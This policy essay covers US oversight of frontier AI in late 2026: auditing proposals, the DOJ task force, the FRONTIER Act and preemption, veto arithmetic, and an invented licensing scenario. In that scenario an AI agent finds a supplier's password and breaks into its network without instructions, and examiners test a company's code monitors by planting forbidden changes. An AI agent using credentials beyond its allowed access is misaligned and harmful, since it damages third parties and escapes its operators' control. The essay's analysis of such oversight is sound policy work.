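Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, has described a possible system in which auditors would report to a company's board, and officials could check the auditors' work and enforce the law. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies' own assurances, he said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such a system would be closer to bank supervision than the accord is, if officials could see what the auditors saw.

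Kupor expects to rely on existing law, enforced by the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC. Lawyers quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* doubt this will be easy, because legislators did not write product-liability and hacking laws with AI models in mind. Federal hacking law, for instance, mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it to a developer whose agents broke into another company's network without instructions.

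The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated focus is mainly on criminals, foreign governments and companies that misuse AI, so it may do little about a developer that follows the law and releases a dangerous model.

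### Bills awaiting the new Congress

Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have not settled on a form of oversight, and Representative Jayapal's bank-style charters are one option. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants an agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft, while Senator Amy Klobuchar has been working on a bill to make developers test models with government experts.

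The most developed House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The bill imposes duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

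As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive. Illinois could presumably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, but somebody would have to decide which law protects people more. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Republican legislator from Utah, who objects to blocking state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI," and a trade association that wants one national standard.

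A strong bill would also have to survive a probable veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 senators might support AI legislation, enough to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" to have a better chance than a comprehensive law.

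### One model under a combined regime

Consider an invented example in which Congress creates an agency to license every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The agency would station examiners inside each company and approve its frontier models before release. Energy Department laboratories would carry out classified tests, and private auditors with federal licences would repeat a sample of each company's other tests.

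In January a licensed developer registers a plan to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer can train without approval unless the agency puts the plan on hold within 30 days, much as the FDA can with a drug trial. Examiners find that 40 people could copy the model's weights. The lead examiner lets training begin on condition that the developer reduces that number to ten before training is half finished. Under the European rules, the developer would notify the Commission at this stage and carry on.

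In May the company wants to run 500 copies of its model internally to write training code. Its safety committee approves, but the examiners can object. They plant 80 forbidden changes in the code, and the company's monitors catch 60. The lead examiner limits the company to 50 copies until the monitors catch at least 76. The company could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a court, but it wants to run the other 450 copies, so it improves the monitors within three weeks.

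In September the developer applies to release the model. The national laboratory reports that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The auditors confirm most of the developer's other results, and the examiners report on the developer's controls. The head of the agency, rather than the examiners, makes the decision, partly to limit the risk of regulatory capture. She approves the model for use on the developer's servers but restricts its full hacking abilities to vetted security teams. She refuses a separate request to publish the weights because nobody could enforce that restriction on downloaded copies.

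The approval includes a change plan that lets the developer retrain the model every week without asking the agency, provided that each new version passes agreed tests comparing it with the approved one. In December the developer wants to let the model make payments from customers' bank accounts. The plan does not cover this, so the developer has to apply again. The agency reviews only the payment tool and its effect on the model's behaviour, and after ten days it allows payments of up to $500.

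In March an agent trying to complete a purchase finds a supplier's password and uses it to enter the supplier's network. An engineer at the developer switches off the payment tool within 20 minutes, without needing permission. The developer reports the incident the next day. Examiners search the logs and find two earlier intrusions the developer had missed. The lead examiner orders the developer to keep the tool off, and the developer has ten days to challenge the order in court.

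The head of the agency still has to decide whether to withdraw approval for the whole model, which in Henry and colleagues' terms means judging whether the probability that it is safe has fallen below the withdrawal cut-off. Because all three intrusions depended on the tool, she leaves the model on sale without it. If she had thought a catastrophe was possible, she could have ordered a complete shutdown. A House bill introduced after the attack on Hugging Face would give the Department of Homeland Security that power, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

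The agency had approved the payment tool, so it has a reason to blame the developer. A separate board therefore investigates the cause, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after an air crash. The supplier sues for its losses, and a jury decides what the developer owes. If Congress has also adopted Ball's protection from lawsuits, a judge must first decide whether it covers harm done by an agent that no customer told to break in.
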